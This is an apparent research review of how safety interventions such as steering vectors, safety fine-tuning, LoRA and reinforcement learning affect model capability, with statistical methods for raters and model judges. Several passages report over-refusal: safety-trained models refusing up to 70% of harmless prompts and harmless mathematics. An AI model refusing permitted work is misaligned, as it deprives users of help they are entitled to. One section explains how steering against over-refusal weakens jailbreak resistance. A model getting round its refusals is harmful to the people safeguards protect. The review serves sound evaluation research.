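For each steered behaviour, 22 to 33 of the pairs (33% to 50%) showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. Steering with random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, though that control was small.

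These side effects appeared in text that had already passed a perplexity check. Ong and colleagues limited each vector to strengths at which perplexity under the unsteered model rose by no more than 20% and the replies did not become very repetitive. (Three vectors later proved to exceed the limit.) A developer who relied on these limits alone to check capability would have missed nearly all of these changes.

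The cosine similarity between two steering vectors poorly predicts the side effects of steering. It is a common shortcut, based on the assumption that if the vectors point in different directions, steering along one will hardly affect the behavior linked to the other. In these tests, raw cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained at most 23%.

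Similarity between steering vectors does not reliably predict side effects, partly because it is symmetric, while side effects can depend on which behavior is steered. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. No symmetric measure can predict both signs correctly in these pairs. Low similarity to the refusal vector did not guarantee safety either.

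Ong and colleagues had more success forecasting side effects by estimating how a vector's effect will travel through later layers. The forecast needs only 1,300 to 2,000 replies from the unsteered model. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It can't replace a test, but it could help a developer decide which tests to run first.

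The judge's scores measure how replies look and do not show whether the model can still do the work. A human rater scored 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and their agreement with the judge met the preset standard on only four. About 64% of the variation lies along one line, from replies full of examples and explanation to terse ones. A vector that shortens replies might lower the judge's rating without reducing the model's ability, or it might remove working that the model needs to solve a mathematics problem. Reporting reply length and accuracy on problems with definite answers helps to distinguish these cases.

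### General, control and robust specificity

With so many possible side effects, a developer needs some way to choose tests. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, start from specificity, meaning how far an intervention changes only its target, and divide it into three kinds:

- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity:** it keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
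- **Robust specificity:** it keeps those related behaviours under unusual conditions, such as prompts designed to trick it.

Of the twelve earlier works they reviewed, eight tested the general kind, two tested the control kind and none tested the robust kind. Wide coverage of one kind doesn't make up for a gap in another. *SteeringSafety* (2025), for example, measures side effects across many safety behaviours but doesn't check whether the steered text stays coherent.

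Goyal and Daumé tested vectors meant to reduce over-refusal. The related behaviour was refusing harmful requests, which they tried to protect by using examples of proper refusals when building the vectors. The unusual condition was a jailbreak, a passage placed before a harmful request to get round the model's refusal. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. Linear probe, SSV and ReFT-r1 learn their vectors by training, and PartialOR removes the part of the vector that overlaps with proper refusal.

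| Method | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 55% | 45% | 97% | 55% |
| DiffMean | +8 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | 0 | +2 | −10 | −30 |
| SSV | +4 | −8 | +3 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +3 | +6 | −3 | −23 |
| PartialOR | +9 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |

Safety on plain harmful requests mostly held up, but with a jailbreak it fell by 19 to 30 points. All three other models also became easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé found a plausible cause in the activations. A jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to jailbroken harmful ones.

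They conclude that general abilities largely survived, because the only statistically significant loss was for SSV on Qwen2.5-7B, where MMLU fell by 29 points. This seems too generous. Each benchmark had 500 questions, and an unpaired significance test on that many would miss a real loss of 7 or 8 points about a third of the time, so the MMLU drops of that size in the table may well be real. Averaging MMLU with GSM8K would have hidden these drops, since DiffMean's mean change over the two benchmarks is only −1 point. Gemma-2-2B's scores barely changed, but they had almost no room to fall. It started at 29% on MMLU, close to guessing, and at 0% on GSM8K because it didn't follow the required answer format.

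Output perplexity detected the collapse on Qwen, rising from about 4 to 16. For DiffMean on Llama, it changed by only 0.04, even though the MMLU score fell by seven points.

The same division works for choosing capability tests. For a vector that reduces flattery, mathematics and programming tests would measure general specificity. A control test would check whether the model still agrees with users who are right, since the vector could easily make it contradict everyone. A robust test would repeat that check late in a long conversation and in languages missing from the examples used to build the vector.

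## Testing a model after safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so any damage it does can affect every request, including harmless ones, whereas a developer can switch steering off for requests that don't need it. Researchers have called this damage the alignment tax since at least 2021, but their tests for it have changed a great deal.

### The alignment tax from 2021 to 2023

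Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether a very mild intervention reduced capability. They placed a 4,600-word prompt of 14 conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each task. On two sets of short Python problems, the prompt made small models worse and models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every model size, though changing the format of the questions had a much larger effect. They warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

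Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that training GPT-3 by reinforcement learning on human preferences lowered its scores on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these declines. But these public tests covered little of what customers did with the models. Classification and questions about a supplied text made up about 6% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing made up 46%.

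OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after safety fine-tuning on the multiple-choice sections of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, although one exam score fell by 6.8 points and another rose by 11.6. Short multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model still completes long solutions or answers harmless requests that sound risky. An early version of GPT-4, for example, refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, so OpenAI added training that rewarded answers to such questions.

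### The losses in "Safety Tax"

Reasoning models made the tax much easier to see. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with three of them, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned all the weights of each one on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, going through the data five times. They did this separately with two datasets:

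- **DirectRefusal** puts the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal.
- **SafeChain** has long reasoning written by another model before each safe answer.

The model s1.1-32B was tested on AIME24 (30 hard competition problems), GPQA and MATH500 (500 competition problems). The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful prompts to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
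|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered the average score by 31 points and left the model worse on all three tests than it was before it learned to reason. Noise can't plausibly explain a drop that large. The 7-point loss from SafeChain is less certain, because the average gives 30 AIME problems as much weight as 500 MATH problems, and the AIME drop is only three problems. Across all 728 questions, the model answered 586 correctly before SafeChain and 548 after. This loss of about 5 points is 2.4 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, so SafeChain probably reduces capability slightly.

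Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1 point and LIMO's by 8, but with 198 questions, neither drop is clear evidence of lost capability on its own. LIMO also gave harmful answers slightly more often after SafeChain (30.5%, up from 29.5%).

The experiment has no sham control, such as fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning. Without one, we can't tell how much of the damage came from learning to refuse and how much from training on short reasoning.

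### Why long reasoning suffers most

A model that has learned from its safety data to reason briefly may stop too soon on a competition problem, which can take thousands of tokens of trying, checking and starting again. It can still get a factual question right, because that may only require recalling one fact.

Small errors also build up over a long solution, as in the 200-token example for perplexity, but they hardly affect a one-step question. So scores on a short-answer test may barely change even when an intervention has ruined a model's mathematics.

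The results fit this explanation, since SafeChain, the dataset with long reasoning, did less damage. But SafeChain also changed the model's behaviour on harmful prompts much less, and weaker training of any kind should do less damage.

### Changing fewer weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that the tax comes from changing more of the model than refusal requires. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

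$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here s is a fixed constant, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A 5,000 by 14,000 matrix has 70 million weights, but at rank 1 the developer trains only 19,000 numbers for it, and every change to the matrix lies along one direction. Full fine-tuning had spread its changes over dozens of directions in most layers.

Rank-1 LoRA fine-tuning on DirectRefusal made three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full fine-tuning did. The LoRA-tuned models' scores on AIME24, GPQA and two sets of programming problems stayed close to those of the original models. Scores dropped slightly in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's programming, and rose for the smallest model.

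These tests could have detected a moderate loss of capability but not a small one. Xue and Mirzasoleiman sampled eight answers to each question. If the variance of a single answer averages 0.12, the standard error of the difference on N fixed questions is √(2 × 0.12/8N), and the smallest detectable loss is about 9 points on AIME and 3.5 on GPQA. They also plotted a checkpoint from each of ten passes through the data. The checkpoint that looks best needs a second test, as does the best steering strength. Their main experiments did not measure over-refusal, which is an obvious risk when all the training examples are refusals.

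Their theory also predicts where LoRA should fail. In a simplified linear model, the loss on the old task is at most about

$$L_{\text{old}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{needed}}}{d}$$

where C is the error of a model that always outputs zero, r_needed is the rank that the new task requires, and d measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. If the rank is one too high, the bound is 83% of C when d is 1.2 but under 1% when d is 118.5. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suppose that reasoning has a high d and simple instruction following a lower one. In line with this, LoRA did not give a good balance of safety and ability on a small Qwen model without reasoning training. They did not measure d for either ability in a real model, so this is a plausible explanation with one result behind it. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't assume LoRA is harmless for every kind of model.

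### Matching the data to the model

SafeChain, whose reasoning a DeepSeek model had written, did the least damage to the DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less harm when it resembles the model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by having the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions, they used the published text instead.

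The reasoning column averages results on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and the safety column averages results on three sets of harmful prompts. The model is the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1.

| Training data | Reasoning, as published | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, as published | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
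| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal but still left a tax of 9 to 16 points. With over 14,000 questions across the four tests, that is far more than chance would produce. Xie and colleagues accordingly claim only to reduce the tax.

One side experiment, which combined rewritten data with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, showed almost no loss of capability. Reasoning averaged 59.2% and safety 98.7%. The score on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, fell by half a point, and even an unpaired test of that size would usually detect a loss of 1.6 points. QLoRA with the published data also preserved reasoning (58.0%), but safety stayed at its starting value of 38.3%. That training seems to have had no effect, so it isn't evidence that a model can be made safer without losing capability.

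Fine-tuning on published DirectRefusal data lowered accuracy on GPQA from 39.9% to 25.8%. Guessing among GPQA's four options earns 25%, so the model lost nearly everything it had above chance, even though the drop was much smaller than the fall from 81.4% to 10.2% on MATH500. The reasoning model's starting score of 28.7% on MMLU-Pro is suspicious, because the ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%. Xie and colleagues capped thinking and answer together at 5,000 tokens, and a reasoning model that ran out of tokens before answering would have counted as wrong.

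The size of the tax also varies between experiments. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same number of passes and the same learning rate, but its MATH500 score fell by 43 points in the first experiment and 18 in the second. In the second experiment, its score on GSM8K, a much easier test, fell by 36 points. Lost mathematical skill alone doesn't explain why the score fell twice as much on the easier test, and someone would have to read the failed answers to find out.

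### Verifiable rewards and the claim of no tax

Reinforcement learning may do less damage than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised training on mathematics lowered scores on six unrelated benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to safety. A model judge rewards the model for assessing the request's safety in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with that reasoning, and offering something useful. Training also includes mathematics, programming and general questions with checkable answers.

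At each update, they compute a gradient g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, they remove the part of the safety gradient that points against reasoning:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

They describe this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". Their proof is weaker than that, because it removes only the first-order effect of each update and leaves a positive upper bound on the total loss. It also covers only the reasoning measured by g_r, and a model can lose other knowledge. These are the scores for two of their models:

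| Model | AIME24 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 56.7% | 92.8% | 39.8% | 89.6% | 48.6% | 65.5% |
| 7B, after | 56.7% | 93.1% | 33.7% | 90.2% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| 14B, before | 66.7% | 94.0% | 50.0% | 88.4% | 67.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B, after | 70.0% | 93.2% | 51.2% | 90.2% | 64.6% | 73.8% |

The 14B model's average rose by half a point, less than one more solved AIME problem would have added. Its MMLU score fell by 3.1 points. If Sun and colleagues ran all 14,042 questions, that drop is over five standard errors and hard to explain as anything but capability damage from the safety fine-tuning. MMLU also fell by 1.3 points in the largest model they trained, which has 671B parameters.

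The 7B model's six-point drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is less clear. The scores are consistent with 166 problems, of which the model solved 66 before fine-tuning and 56 after. An unpaired test of that size usually detects only losses of about 15 points or more, so it can neither confirm nor rule out a serious loss of programming ability. Without the gradient correction, the model solved only two fewer problems, which is little evidence that the correction helps.

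Even an unchanged score would not fully show that safety training left capabilities intact. The same training included mathematics and programming, and gains from that material could hide a loss caused by the safety examples. A fair control would be the same run without the safety examples.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small change with a method that tries random adjustments to the weights and repeatedly moves towards those that earn more reward. The 3-billion-parameter model VibeThinker solved 186 of 200 mathematics problems before these adjustments and 185 after. At that accuracy, an unpaired statistical test on 200 problems usually fails to detect losses below 7 points. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one mathematics test and did not test over-refusal.

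### Over-refusal

The biggest side effect in the results of Sun and colleagues is the refusal of harmless prompts, which the reasoning scores don't measure. On three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the 7B model refused 4.7% before SAVeR² and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless prompts to the training brought this down to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate. The safety scores published for the 7B model match those of the version that refused 47.7%, so the reasoning scores in the table probably belong to that version too.

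Xie and colleagues found the same problem with far less training. The original s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal. After training on ten examples from any one of their three datasets, it refused between 48% and 70%. Training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which also contains harmless requests, led to 19% refusals, compared with 56% after training on only ten harmful examples from it. Steering can also reduce over-refusal, though at some risk to safety under jailbreaks.

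Over-refusal can also lower scores on tests of other abilities, because most scoring software counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal repeated stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they use this to explain why the models' MATH500 answers shared so few words with the original model's. If they are right, part of the 71-point drop on MATH500 comes from refusals to do harmless mathematics, and more training on mathematics would be the wrong remedy for that part.

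Sorting every answer into categories separates these losses. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 harmless questions:

| Original model | Modified: correct | Modified: wrong | Modified: refused | Modified: malformed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 702 | 18 | 70 | 10 | 800 |
| Wrong | 18 | 152 | 20 | 0 | 190 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 720 | 170 | 90 | 20 | 1,000 |

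Accuracy fell from 80% to 72% after safety fine-tuning, mostly because the model refused questions it had previously answered correctly. Of the 98 correct answers that disappeared, 70 became refusals, 10 became malformed, and 18 became wrong, while 18 wrong answers became correct. On the 890 questions that the model tried to answer both before and after fine-tuning, it got 720 right each time. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model lost knowledge. Finding out whether it still knows the answers it refused to give requires elicitation.

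Accuracy on attempted questions is not enough on its own, because a model can raise it by refusing harder questions. Comparing the two models only on questions that both attempted is fairer, although those questions may be easier than the rest. The overall accuracy of 72% also belongs in the report because it measures how often a user gets a correct answer.

Malformed answers include replies cut off by the token limit and answers in a format the software can't read. A developer can rerun the first kind with a higher limit and read the second kind by hand. In safety tests, counting malformed answers as safe makes a model look better. VibeThinker gave a final answer to only 63.8% of one set of 1,200 harmful prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Latif and colleagues point out that counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7% without any change in behaviour.

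"I don't know" answers also need their own category. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score them zero, the same as wrong answers. A model that starts answering "I don't know" to questions it used to get wrong has improved, but its score stays the same.

Mathematics and general knowledge tests contain few questions that a lightly trained model would refuse, so it is worth also running a set of harmless prompts from sensitive areas, such as medicine, chemistry and computer security. The scheme that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 is a good start for classifying the replies. It separated refusals in the desired style, evasive or rambling refusals, disallowed content and safe answers. A simple search for "I can't" would miss rambling refusals.

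### Confidence, variety and long tasks

A model can keep every answer and still become less useful if its confidence stops meaning anything. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. To measure this, researchers sort N answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

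Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and ECE stands for expected calibration error. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and gives each answer a probability of 0.70, so its ECE is 0. If training raises every probability to 0.95 and changes no answers, accuracy stays at 70% but ECE rises to 0.25. A doctor or programmer who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would now miss most of the mistakes.

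GPT-4's confidence on a subset of MMLU closely matched its accuracy before post-training but was much less reliable afterwards, even though its average exam score hardly changed. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem in a later model, Llama-3.1-8B, which was well calibrated on MMLU as a base model but markedly overconfident in its post-trained versions.

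It is harder to say how much of this is due to safety training. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) cautions that comparing released base and chat models mixes the effects of human feedback, instruction tuning, safety filtering and formatting. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down the cause by comparing three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimization. This suggests the training method matters, so a developer who uses preference training for safety should measure calibration just before and just after it.

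A model's answers can also become less varied without any change in accuracy. A model that solves each of 100 problems half the time and a model that always solves 50 of them and never the rest both score 50% on a single attempt. Given 32 attempts per problem, the first will almost certainly solve all 100, while the second will still solve only 50. For this reason, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compares success on one attempt with success in 32, and finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics could improve both. The same comparison after safety training would show whether the model has stopped trying different approaches.

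Small refusal rates have a larger effect on long agent tasks, where a model takes many steps with tools. A model that refuses 1% of harmless steps at random has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a refusal. Real refusals probably cluster by type of task, so that an agent always stops when repairing a security flaw but never when sorting invoices. A benchmark of single questions would show a one-point loss in either case. Running the original and fine-tuned models on a few dozen complete tasks, and recording where each failed run stopped, would show which kinds of work the fine-tuned model can no longer finish.

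## Using human raters and model judges

Researchers found some of the damage in earlier experiments, such as an unlearned model's trouble with simple C programs, only by reading the replies. Reading a few dozen replies can uncover a problem but gives little idea of how common it is. Measuring its frequency takes hundreds of judgements, from people or a model judge, collected in a way that doesn't favour either the original or the modified model.

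### How to run a blinded comparison

In a blinded paired comparison, raters see two answers to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the modified model, and choose the better one without knowing which is which. A researcher can set it up like this:

1. Pick the prompts before looking at any answers, and generate both answers with the same settings.
2. Put the two answers in random order for each prompt, and remove anything that identifies the model.
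3. Let raters declare a tie, and ask for a short reason for each preference, such as a factual error, a refusal or clumsy wording.
4. Recruit raters who could answer the prompts themselves, such as programmers for code and doctors for medical questions.
5. Have two people rate some of the same pairs, and report how often they agree.
6. Mix in some pairs in which both answers come from the original model, to see how often raters prefer one answer when there is no damage to find.

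The result is a win rate for the modified model, with each tie counted as half a win. If the two models are equally good and a share t of the n comparisons are ties, its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1-t}{4n}}$$

With 400 comparisons and no ties, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points. A win rate of 44% is then 2.4 standard errors below 50%, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. The smallest loss that 400 comparisons can reliably detect is about 7 points, so a true win rate of 48% would usually go unnoticed. Reliably detecting a loss that small takes about 4,900 comparisons.

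Allowing ties can make damage much easier to detect when it affects only a few answers. Suppose an intervention ruins 20 of 400 answers and leaves the rest as good as before. If raters must pick a winner, their choices on the other 380 pairs are close to coin tosses, and the modified model's expected win rate is 47.5%, one standard error below even. If they call all 380 pairs ties, the modified model has 20 losses and no wins, which is very strong evidence of damage. Results from real raters will fall between these two cases, because raters often prefer one of two equally good answers for its style.

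The 400 comparisons also have to be independent. If four people each rate the same 100 pairs, and their verdicts on a pair correlate at 0.5, the 400 ratings contain about as much information as 160 independent ones. The same 44% is then only 1.5 standard errors below 50%.

Careless raters make a damaged model look better. If a third of the verdicts are random, a true win rate of 44% becomes 46%. This is one reason to report agreement, usually as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

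$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 70% of pairs. If both choose "first", "second" and "tie" equally often, p_e is 33% and kappa is 0.55. If both call 80% of pairs ties, p_e is 66% and kappa is only 0.12, because raters who choose "tie" that often would agree on most pairs by chance.

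Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) describe their rating procedure in unusual detail in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*. They changed GPT-2 to reduce social bias and toxic output, then had three college students rate 200 texts from each of three models without knowing which model had produced them. The students scored each text on its own from 1 to 5. Before rating for bias, they took a two-hour course on biased language and had to pass a quiz. Agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.63 for bias and 0.79 for toxicity.

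The bias ratings took each student about two and a half hours. If each student rated all 600 texts, they spent about 15 seconds on each one. That is long enough to judge the fluency of a passage of up to 30 tokens, but too short to check a program or a proof.

### Cheap metrics and human ratings

The weakest results for perplexity come from Mukherjee and colleagues, who studied models that rewrite sentences in a different style. GPT-2 perplexity had a correlation of 0.13 with human fluency ratings when models changed the sentiment of English sentences, and 0.06 when they removed toxic language. Perplexity therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in fluency ratings (the square of the correlation) in both tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the target style raised the correlation only to 0.14 in both.

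Low correlations are partly to be expected when nearly all the texts are fluent, because fluency then varies little. This may explain some of the result from Mukherjee and colleagues, who tested mostly capable language models. Yang, Yi and colleagues found a higher correlation of 0.41 across single sentences. One of their three models often produced badly formed text, and raters gave it 2.03 for fluency, compared with 4.03 for the original GPT-2. Perplexity detects such severe damage well, which probably accounts for much of the 0.41.

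Perplexity becomes less informative when developers select for it. The toxicity method in the same paper regenerates any text whose perplexity is too high, using a weaker intervention. With a strict threshold, this lowered average perplexity to 22.6, below the original model's 25.5, and Yang, Yi and colleagues concluded that the method had improved fluency. However, their human raters scored the method's fluency at 3.77 and the original model's at 3.86, so there is no sign that people noticed an improvement.

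An automatic metric can also suggest a loss of quality that human raters don't see. Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, trained an addition to GPT-2 that steers it away from toxic text. Their model's output had a perplexity of 159.7, which is 67% higher than the 95.6 for a rival method called DExperts, although their text gives the increase as 109%. Yet 45 people recruited online rated its grammar and fluency slightly better than the rival's and found no difference in coherence. A polite continuation of an offensive prompt is improbable text, so we would expect a method that works to raise perplexity somewhat. The raters did not compare either method with the original GPT-2, whose perplexity was 59.1, so their ratings can't show how much the intervention reduced fluency.

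### Why a metric can rank systems well and texts badly

Other researchers report correlations above 0.9 for perplexity, and both kinds of result can be right. Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, collected rewrites from eight systems that turn informal English into formal English and the reverse. Two proficient English speakers rated each of the 640 rewrites from 0 to 100. Lai and colleagues computed perplexity with versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the target style:

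| Comparison with human fluency ratings | Informal to formal | Formal to informal |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across the averages of eight systems | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Pairs of single texts ranked correctly | 76% | 68% |
| Correlation across texts from one system | 0.30 to 0.62 | 0.00 to 0.42 |

For the formal rewrites, five systems had average perplexities between 26 and 57, and the other three between 152 and 218. Any metric that separates these two groups gets a high correlation across systems, even if it can't rank the systems within either group. For the informal rewrites, the correlation across texts was below 0.05 for four of the eight systems.

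Averaging explains the rest. Suppose the human rating of a text is S + T and its metric score is S + U. S is the general quality of the system that wrote it, and T and U are everything else that affects the two scores for that text. If T and U are unrelated and have the same variance σ², the correlation between averages over n texts is

$$r_n = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

If the variance between systems is 1 and σ² is 4, the correlation is 0.20 for single texts and 0.91 for averages over 40 texts. Within one system the correlation is zero, because S is the same for every text. So a metric can rank systems well without giving any information about which of a system's answers are good.

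Measuring capability damage usually means comparing two similar systems. If the variance between systems falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation for averages over 40 texts drops from 0.91 to 0.50. When Lai and colleagues kept only the best systems, metrics of style and content agreed less with raters. A high correlation across very different systems is therefore weak evidence that a metric can detect a small loss.

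Using more texts reduces random error but not errors that affect every text in the same direction. If safety fine-tuning makes a model give stock refusals, output perplexity falls on each refusal, and scoring a thousand more would make the result more precise but still misleading.

Disagreement between raters also limits these correlations. In the formality study, the two raters' fluency scores had a correlation of 0.66. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, even a perfect metric could reach a correlation of only about 0.89 with their average. Most of the correlations for single texts are far lower than that, so noisy ratings explain only a small part of why they are low.

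### What human raters miss

Researchers usually judge metrics against human ratings, but these mostly measure what a reader notices quickly. Lai and colleagues asked whether a native speaker could have written the sentence, and Yang, Yi and colleagues asked whether the text was well formed and meaningful. On either question, as with the AxBench ratings, a fluent but wrong answer could get full marks. Even when the instructions ask about correctness, raters may well prefer a confident, neatly formatted answer if they can't spot the mistake.

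Planting errors is a good way to measure how many errors raters miss. The researcher takes some of the original model's correct answers, changes a figure or a line of code in each, and mixes them into the comparison. If raters catch 12 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about 40% of similar errors in the modified model's answers. A rise of 3 percentage points in the error rate they report would then correspond to a true rise of about 5 points. The estimate is rough with 20 planted errors, and it applies only to errors like them.

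Long tasks are even harder to rate, because a rater who reads only the final summary may not learn that the agent skipped a step or broke another part of the program. Reading the whole record might take 20 minutes per comparison, or 133 hours for 400 comparisons. It usually makes more sense to run automatic tests on the result and have experts review only the failed runs.

### How well model judges agree with people

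A model judge takes far less time than a person and can detect problems that perplexity and embedding similarity miss, such as an irrelevant answer. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two judges with human ratings of the English rewrites. Each cell lists the correlation for changing sentiment, then the one for removing toxic language.

| What people rated | Cheap metric | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
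| Fluency | 0.13, 0.06 (GPT-2 perplexity) | 0.43, 0.16 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Preserved content | 0.54, 0.28 (cosine similarity) | 0.42, 0.46 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Overall quality | 0.32, −0.04 (three metrics combined) | 0.73, 0.65 | 0.08, 0.18 |

GPT-4 was much better than the simple automatic metrics at judging overall quality, but the small Llama judge was nearly useless. In the sentiment task, GPT-4 was worse than cosine similarity at judging how well content was preserved. Its result on overall quality probably benefits from how well it recognised a successful change of style, where its correlations were 0.92 and 0.74. The equivalent for a safety intervention is recognising that the model now behaves as intended, which doesn't establish whether it still writes well. GPT-4's correlations were far lower on fluency, which is closer to capability damage.

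GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably match human judgments more closely. But the Llama results are a reason to check the particular judge being used, because good results from one model don't carry over to another.

Papers often report a judge's agreement with itself, which is much weaker evidence than agreement with human raters. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) steered GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B away from toxic text and had GPT-4o mini grade continuations as incoherent, somewhat incoherent or coherent. Grades from three runs agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.77, so they are fairly repeatable. However, a judge that always prefers the longer answer would agree with itself perfectly and could still disagree with every human rater.

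The judge was still useful in that experiment. At high steering strengths, it rated almost none of GPT-2's continuations as fluent, while the average score on seven standard benchmarks stayed stable. Goyal and colleagues took the stable scores to mean that steering had preserved the model's general abilities. That seems too generous for GPT-2, since a model that almost never writes fluently has lost an ability most users need.

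### Biases and small losses

Model judges often favour the answer they read first, longer answers, and text written by their own model family. Order matters most: if a judge picks the first of two equal answers 60% of the time and the modified model's answer always comes second, that model wins 40% of the time even if it is undamaged. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders, count a win only when the two verdicts agree, and otherwise record a tie. To control for length, researchers can report the win rate separately for pairs of similar length, which is especially useful when safety fine-tuning has made answers shorter. The judge should come from a different family from the models under test.

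A safety judge can also misclassify capability damage as harmfulness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on science questions with one-letter answers, and the model then answered many safety questions with a single character. The safety judge, Llama Guard 3, classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Across their versions of the model, measured harmfulness rose with the perplexity of the output. A developer relying only on the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model had become dangerous, when it had mostly lost the ability to answer. Checking whether a reply makes sense before checking whether it is safe would separate capability damage from harmful behavior.

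That damage was severe, and there is much less evidence on whether judges can detect small losses. Ong and colleagues found poor agreement between their judge and a human rater in 2026, and GPT-4's MT-Bench grades are noisy. Both give reason to doubt that judges can detect small losses, so a researcher who reports that a judge found no damage needs to show that the judge could have detected it.

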